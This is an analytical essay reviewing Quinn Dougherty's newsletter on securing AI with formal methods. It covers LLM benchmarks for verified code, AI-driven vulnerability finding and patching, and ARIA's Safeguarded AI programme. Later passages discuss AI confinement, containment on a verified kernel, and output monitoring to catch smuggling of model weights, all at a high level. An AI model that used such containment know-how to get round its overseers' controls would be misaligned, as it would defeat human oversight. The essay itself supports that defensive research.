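Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean user has to build more of the proof by hand. Verus programs must also handle machine-level details, such as numbers that grow too large for their storage. The sets of tasks differed between languages, so the gap is hard to measure exactly. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides matching specifications of 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% of them in Dafny. Dafny is easier, but its 82% is probably also partly due to easy tasks.

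Bursuc and colleagues kept FVAPPS out of the Lean figures because its specifications were weaker. GPT-5 solved 38% of the FVAPPS tasks, without the unit tests. In a small manual check of successful solutions to the other tasks, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

The low Lean score counts against the simple version of the Curry-Howard argument. Specialised provers were already solving more than half of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, when GPT-5 managed 17.9% of these mostly short programs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the provers used far more computation. But Bursuc and colleagues thought the score was low mainly because models had been trained on mathematical proofs in Lean and not on verifying code. Tan adds that there is far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from.

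Results improved quickly in 2026, partly because researchers let models work as agents that could use Lean's tools and revise their work. In *P³* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 solved 72% of one set of Lean tasks without special guidance. It solved 67.7% when told to write the program before the proof, and 77.2% when it planned the two together. This fits what Dougherty and Mehta had seen with Sonnet's loops, that a correct program can still be a bad starting point for a proof.

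The sharpest change was on CLEVER, which is also part of the Vericoding benchmark. In 2025 the nine models together solved 8.1% of its 161 tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that newer agents solved up to 96.2% of the tasks that made sense. Sosso and colleagues judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of the 161. CLEVER's creators had themselves criticised FVAPPS for incomplete specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran only 423 of the Vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks and left out FVAPPS and CLEVER because of their specifications.

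Agents also did well on code from real projects. In early 2026 Dougherty welcomed VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 Lean tasks from 23 software verification projects, because it wasn't about mathematics. By October, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 had solved all 100 tasks in one subset for about $111, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). It solved 96 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use. Claude Fable 5 solved 96 without the agent.

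*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a much bigger job, in which coding agents working in parallel took six weeks to port CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean, including the proof that compiled programs behave as their source code requires. A commenter on Dougherty's October 2025 memo had guessed that AI wouldn't rewrite whole codebases well enough to matter until 2027 or 2028. The port came sooner than that, although the agents had an existing specification and proof to follow, which most software lacks.

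AI improved first at mathematics and then at verified software, as Dougherty had predicted. This isn't strong evidence that the first improvement caused the second. The best results on software came from general-purpose models that had also become much better at ordinary programming, and their better programming alone could explain much of the gain.

### Hardening widely used software

Dougherty wanted AI to secure the software everyone depends on before a dangerous AI could attack it. In April 2025 he described himself as almost the central example of people who hoped for this. He was responding to *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* (2025), in which niplav asked anyone making that argument to say who would pay.

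Dougherty put niplav's median estimate at about $1 billion in tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Niplav's post gives about $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from $31 million to $168 billion. The estimate excludes testing infrastructure and the people who would supervise the work. Niplav also expected volunteer maintainers to struggle with the number of patches, and pointed out that some flaws are in hardware, where a software fix is slow or impossible.

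To address maintainers' distrust of AI-written code, Dougherty proposed proving the patches correct. Maintainers could help write the specification, and would then need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Niplav liked the idea but recalled that proofs for some verified systems were more than ten times as long as the code, which would add to the cost.

Dougherty judged whether the project was worth the money by comparing its cost with that of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. One estimate put the outage's cost to large companies at $5 billion. He admitted that a project to patch public software might not have prevented it. The comparison also depends on using Niplav's median estimate of the project's cost. A few very expensive scenarios raise the mean to about $140 billion, and at that price preventing one such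 outage would not come close to justifying the project.

Even at the lower price, Dougherty doubted that the project would be cost-effective, because open-source software was "pretty hardened already". His example was curl, a widely used data-transfer tool with 23 published vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Niplav replied that curl was an old project with an unusually dedicated developer. A bigger problem is that these numbers include only the flaws people had found, and AI was about to make finding others much easier.

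In the first issue of 2026, Dougherty said the situation looked "offense dominated", meaning attackers had the advantage, and called on readers to help harden software quickly. He reported that the company AISLE had used AI to find 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. According to the title of a post by Stanislav Fort in LessWrong's *Secure Program Synthesis* collection, AI found 12 out of 12. AISLE apparently found them without formal methods. A year earlier, Dougherty had been telling people about his plan for an agent that would find bugs, patch them and prove the patches correct, with OpenSSL as a possible target, but he had dropped it.

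Events at curl also undercut his earlier view. Willison (2026) quotes its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who said in April that a flood of worthless AI-written reports had given way to as many real ones, many of them "really good". Stenberg was spending hours a day on them. This shows that 18 published vulnerabilities a year was a poor guide to how many remained, though it doesn't show how many of the reported flaws were serious.

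By then companies had started doing roughly the work whose cost niplav had estimated. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which security experts check AI findings and fix the code with its maintainers. The project covered 19 software projects in its first week, including curl, Go and Python. Dougherty later called niplav's post "wildly prescient" about Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity effort around Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Finding flaws may cost less than niplav feared. Schneier noted in *Entries Tagged "patching"* that Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier expected attackers to benefit as well as defenders.

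Dougherty was therefore right that AI would be used to harden software on a large scale, and wrong in 2025 about how much there was to fix. The OpenSSL findings don't support his view that proofs should be central to the work. Proofs still offer assurance that bug-hunting can't, because fixing 12 flaws doesn't show that no others remain.

### The bet on mathematics companies

Dougherty estimated in October 2025 that between $100 million and $10 billion had gone into automated mathematics that year from venture capital, philanthropy and the large AI companies. He thought many start-ups without a clear product were publicising mathematical results to attract investors and staff. He expected most of them to turn to program synthesis in 2026, though one had insisted to him that it only wanted to solve mathematics problems. He warned that none of this investment would improve AI security unless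 somebody directed it there.

Harmonic is the best evidence for his forecast. Its system Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, and the company raised $120 million late that year. Dougherty saw signs of a product for hardware and wondered whether he already deserved credit for the forecast. But the forecast was about "most" companies, and he never said which ones he was counting or what would qualify as a turn. He had offered to work out terms for a bet, which would have made the forecast much easier to score.

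His memo also predicted that companies going straight to program synthesis would take a substantial lead over those that started with mathematics. *Apr-May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* introduced three new companies, Midspiral, Sequent and Sigil Logic, the first of which applies formal methods to web development. Their arrival shows that founders saw an opening, but not that they were ahead of the companies that started with mathematics. Neither prediction accounted for competition from the large AI companies. If Fable 5 can solve 96 of 100 real verification tasks on its own, a specialised start-up of either kind needs to sell more than a model that writes proofs.

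## Safeguarded AI, other funders and the change of name

General-purpose models also upset the plans of Safeguarded AI, the research programme the newsletter followed most closely. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad" and first author of the GSAI position paper, designed the programme, which has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA, the programme would build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. It would have quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

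ARIA originally divided the work into three technical areas. TA1 would build the languages and tools, TA2 would do the machine learning, and TA3 would apply the results in industry. ARIA invited proposals for one part or another so often that Dougherty joked in October 2025 that he had finally published an issue with no Safeguarded AI call open. (His welcome issue had also found ARIA closed.)

### Building the tools

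TA1 has to give people and AI systems a shared way to write down world models, specifications and proof certificates. Dougherty explained its parts in February 2025. For TA1.1, the theory, ARIA hired specialists in probability and in category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. TA1.2 is the backend, which stores models and checks certificates. TA1.3 is the user interface. Dougherty asked readers to imagine a power plant expert explaining the plant to an AI, and hoped the process would not be too painful. ARIA (2025) describes a fourth part, TA1.4, on how groups can agree on safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk.

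A certificate can be much shorter than a step-by-step proof. *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann published in May 2026, sets out the programme's current plan and gives a Lyapunov function as one example. This function assigns every state of a system a number, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance from its target temperature at every step. The square of the distance is then a Lyapunov function, because each step cuts it to a quarter. An engineer who has this function only needs to check what one step does to it, rather than simulate the machine's whole future. For a large system, such a function is hard to find but still fairly easy to check, so an untrusted AI can search for one.

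Many people and AI agents will also edit the same world model at once. David Jaz Myers had proposed comparing versions in a way that suits each type of file, instead of line by line as Git does. Dougherty also wanted such a system to handle differences between the types themselves. For instance, adding a column to the table in Myers's example changes the table's format as well as its contents.

World models raise a harder problem, because two edits can clash even if they are in different parts of a file. Say a power line is rated for 100 megawatts and carries 50. One engineer connects a factory that uses 30, and another connects a data centre that uses 30. Either edit alone would bring the load to a safe 80, but together they bring it to 110. Git would merge them without reporting a conflict if they were far enough apart in the file. In Ammann's plan, the software would merge the models,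 not their text, and would show the engineers which constraint the merge breaks. It could also refuse to save a change that lacks a valid proof.

Dougherty expected TA1 to become "a fairly normal software project" once the theorists had solved the conceptual problems. That seems optimistic, since the 2026 plan calls for many AI agents to edit and check proofs in parallel, on models that could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. The plan compares its highest ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Dougherty thought someone could use the cost of similar software projects to estimate whether the budget was realistic, but he left that out of the newsletter.

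### The cancelled £18 million organisation

TA2 was going to create a new organisation. In spring 2025, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a proposal. One group would then receive £18 million to train AI systems that could use TA1's tools.

*Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June call for proposals for that grant, shows how much ARIA worried about who would control the results. The host had to be a UK non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to keep decisions about the technology in the service of humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They could write up to 40 pages on the organisation but only 10 on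 the technical questions.

Dougherty had mixed feelings about the plan in April 2025. He had heard people describe it as something like a "new frontier lab", which he sarcastically called music to his ears. He compared people who build powerful AI for defence to Boromir in *The Lord of the Rings*, who wants to use the enemy's ring to protect his city. But he was only really worried about organisations that push the limits of scaling, and TA2 would adapt existing models for a narrow purpose. He felt "pretty good" about it and was curious whether he would be proved wrong.

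He never found out, because ARIA cancelled the selection close to the deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive.

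Dougherty thought the reasoning was roughly right, but was surprised that ARIA hadn't foreseen this. He regarded Dalrymple as someone who already expected a lot from scaling. He speculated that the team had been frightened by how hard it is to give a new organisation good incentives along with millions of pounds, but said they should have foreseen that too.

ARIA's own call partly justifies his surprise. In it, ARIA asked applicants to predict their progress over two years while "accounting for generic AI capabilities improvements", and to measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, so the planners had considered that general models would improve. Dalrymple explained that he had misjudged the speed. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations.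 This explanation is believable, and the success of general-purpose models at writing verified software in 2026 makes the decision look sensible. Nothing in ARIA's account supports the theory about incentives.

The cancellation left a gap in the schedule, because the new organisation was supposed to approve the requirements for TA1's software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1, but Ammann still listed maintenance among the open questions in 2026. Some applicants had also made plans that depended on the grant. Dougherty knew of at least one venture that had started from such plans, and he didn't think its founders were giving up.

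### From industry to cybersecurity

TA3 was supposed to show that the approach works in practice. ARIA (2024) planned a first phase of £5.4 million for ten teams and a second phase of £8.4 million. In the end there were nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One project, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

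ARIA later dropped the second phase but let the existing projects finish. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the applications were meant to show a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense as long as companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, but they were releasing it anyway. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would help society withstand AI-related threats instead. This changed the programme's purpose, whereas the end of TA2 had mainly changed who would do the work.

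| Original area | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates | ARIA expanded it with TA2's £18 million |
| TA2, machine learning | £18 million for one new non-profit | ARIA cancelled it in autumn 2025 |
| TA3, applications | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million, for uses in industry | ARIA dropped the second phase, renamed the area TA2 and turned first to cybersecurity |

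In early 2026 Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. Dougherty called Safeguarded AI "controversial scifi" that he had supported almost from the start. He expected Ammann to push hard for uses of formal methods in AI security.

The new call opened on 18 May. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million effort to test whether AI can make high-assurance cyber defence practical. The call offers three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software and prove its key security properties. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists another £2 million to £3 million for a "red team" to attack that software. The blue teams work in eight-week cycles and must state their assumptions about the attacker. The red team is a sensible addition because a proof doesn't protect against attacks that its assumptions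 exclude.

ARIA says it has since funded eight projects through the call, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It now accepts further proposals on a rolling basis through the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*.

### Other funders, as Dougherty saw them

Dougherty found little money for GSAI outside ARIA. In the welcome issue, he reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's deadline had passed a few weeks earlier. Neel Nanda, who had a budget to give away through the funding platform Manifund, had told him in a private message that he was pessimistic about GSAI and unlikely to fund it. Manifund still had about $1 million available for AI, and Dougherty suggested that readers try its other grant-makers.

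Dougherty gave his fullest account in February 2025, in his reply to Hatfield-Dodds. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, was "super unplugged from GSAI and not interested". He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund wasn't taking part at all, even though some of the position paper's authors helped choose its grants. He thought the large AI companies worked on proofs for fun, for publicity or to improve their products, not because of any plan for safety.

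The exceptions were ARIA and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit funded partly by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Dougherty counted the Beneficial AI Foundation, which develops formal verification tools, as part of the same circle. He considered this a great place to start and said the field shouldn't complain.

This is one insider's impression, and he cited no statement from Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A funder may make no grants in a small field because it rejected the idea or because it saw few good proposals. He was also describing interest in GSAI as a whole, and work on secure software could be funded under other names. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, for example, includes formal verification of critical infrastructure in a broader call on AI security. Dougherty told readers in October 2025 that a grant-maker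 from the SL5 Taskforce, a group working on very high security for AI data centres, had up to $100,000 to distribute. Some of its interests, particularly the protection of cloud infrastructure, overlapped with the newsletter's.

### Dougherty's own interests

Dougherty had connections with some of the funders and organisations he wrote about. He passed on the Beneficial AI Foundation's request for interviews with people who write proofs, and later announced the launch of the foundation's main product, Verilib. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, was one of his co-authors on the Vericoding benchmark. The February 2025 issue includes a joking disclaimer that the views are not those of his employer or his mother, but it doesn't name the employer.

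He probably also received a grant from ARIA. In January 2025 he advertised a call under Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area that then included Safeguarded AI. In the November-December issue he linked to ARIA's announcement of the first projects in that area and invited readers to spot him on the page. He gave neither the amount nor the topic, which was poor disclosure from someone who regularly wrote about ARIA.

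Quinn wrote on LessWrong in 2026 that he had sent each of his last couple of grant proposals to several funders. He also wrote that a funder he didn't name had paid Forall R&D to study AI-accelerated fuzzing. Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and the AI would improve the testing setup while the tests were running. The result was negative, and he said he still had to write it up.

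None of this shows that money influenced his coverage. He criticised ARIA's planning over TA2, and his complaint about Open Philanthropy was unlikely to help him get a grant there. But the field has so few funders that almost anyone who knew enough to write the newsletter would also be applying to them for money, so readers needed to know more about his grants than he told them.

### Why the name changed

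In October 2025 Dougherty asked readers what they thought about a new name. He considered "guaranteed safe AI" not completely wrong, but thought he could find something "even less wrong". The next issue appeared as *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* and gave three reasons:

- GSAI was "very scifi", and he saw more value in fairly easy and uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default.
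- The word "guarantee" didn't suggest Swiss cheese.
- He wanted to connect AI security and formal methods more directly than the GSAI label allowed.

The term "AI security" also needed explaining, because some researchers, such as those at Palisade Research, study how well AI systems can hack. Dougherty meant keeping an AI contained. He gave his plainest definition in a prompt to an image generator for the newsletter's new artwork, where he described his work ("my whole thing") as AI confinement by means of formal verification.

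Dougherty told readers that the scope would stay largely the same, apart from a stronger focus on security. The old name had never described the newsletter very well, since he paid much more attention to verified software than to world models. The new name suits his interests better, though many later items are about securing ordinary software, which does little to confine an AI unless that software is part of the system containing it.

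The same issue announced a grant for communications and strategy from a "Funder of Presently Undisclosed Provenance", who would support the newsletter for six months. Dougherty said the newsletter would get more care as a result. He deserves credit for disclosing the grant, but readers couldn't tell whether he was writing about his funder.

### The 2026 issues

The grant did not restore the monthly schedule. In the first issue of 2026, which covered January to March, Dougherty apologised for another long gap. He had moved to Washington and started a reading group on AI security. He narrowed the newsletter's scope because blog posts about secure program synthesis were increasing so quickly. He thought the crucial question was whether anyone would apply the advances to AI security, and told readers to assume that by default nobody would.

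One example in that issue of what Dougherty had in mind is muInference, a project that runs a small AI model on top of seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. His entire comment on it in his draft was "Dude." He had already used it as a sealed-off component in a simulated network. The proof covers the core but not the model, so it supports containment of the AI but doesn't establish how the AI will behave. He also listed two papers on checking a model's output, which could help catch someone smuggling out the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network.

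A short "emergency edition" followed because mentors had only a week left to apply for a new fellowship in secure program synthesis. The April-May issue was also rushed out, during a hackathon on the same subject, and contained no research. In it, Dougherty mentioned Ammann's new call and promised to discuss it properly in the next issue.

The latest known issue covers June and July 2026. In it, Dougherty admitted that he hadn't written the discussion, and pointed readers to a job advertisement from Ammann for someone to help run the £20 million call.
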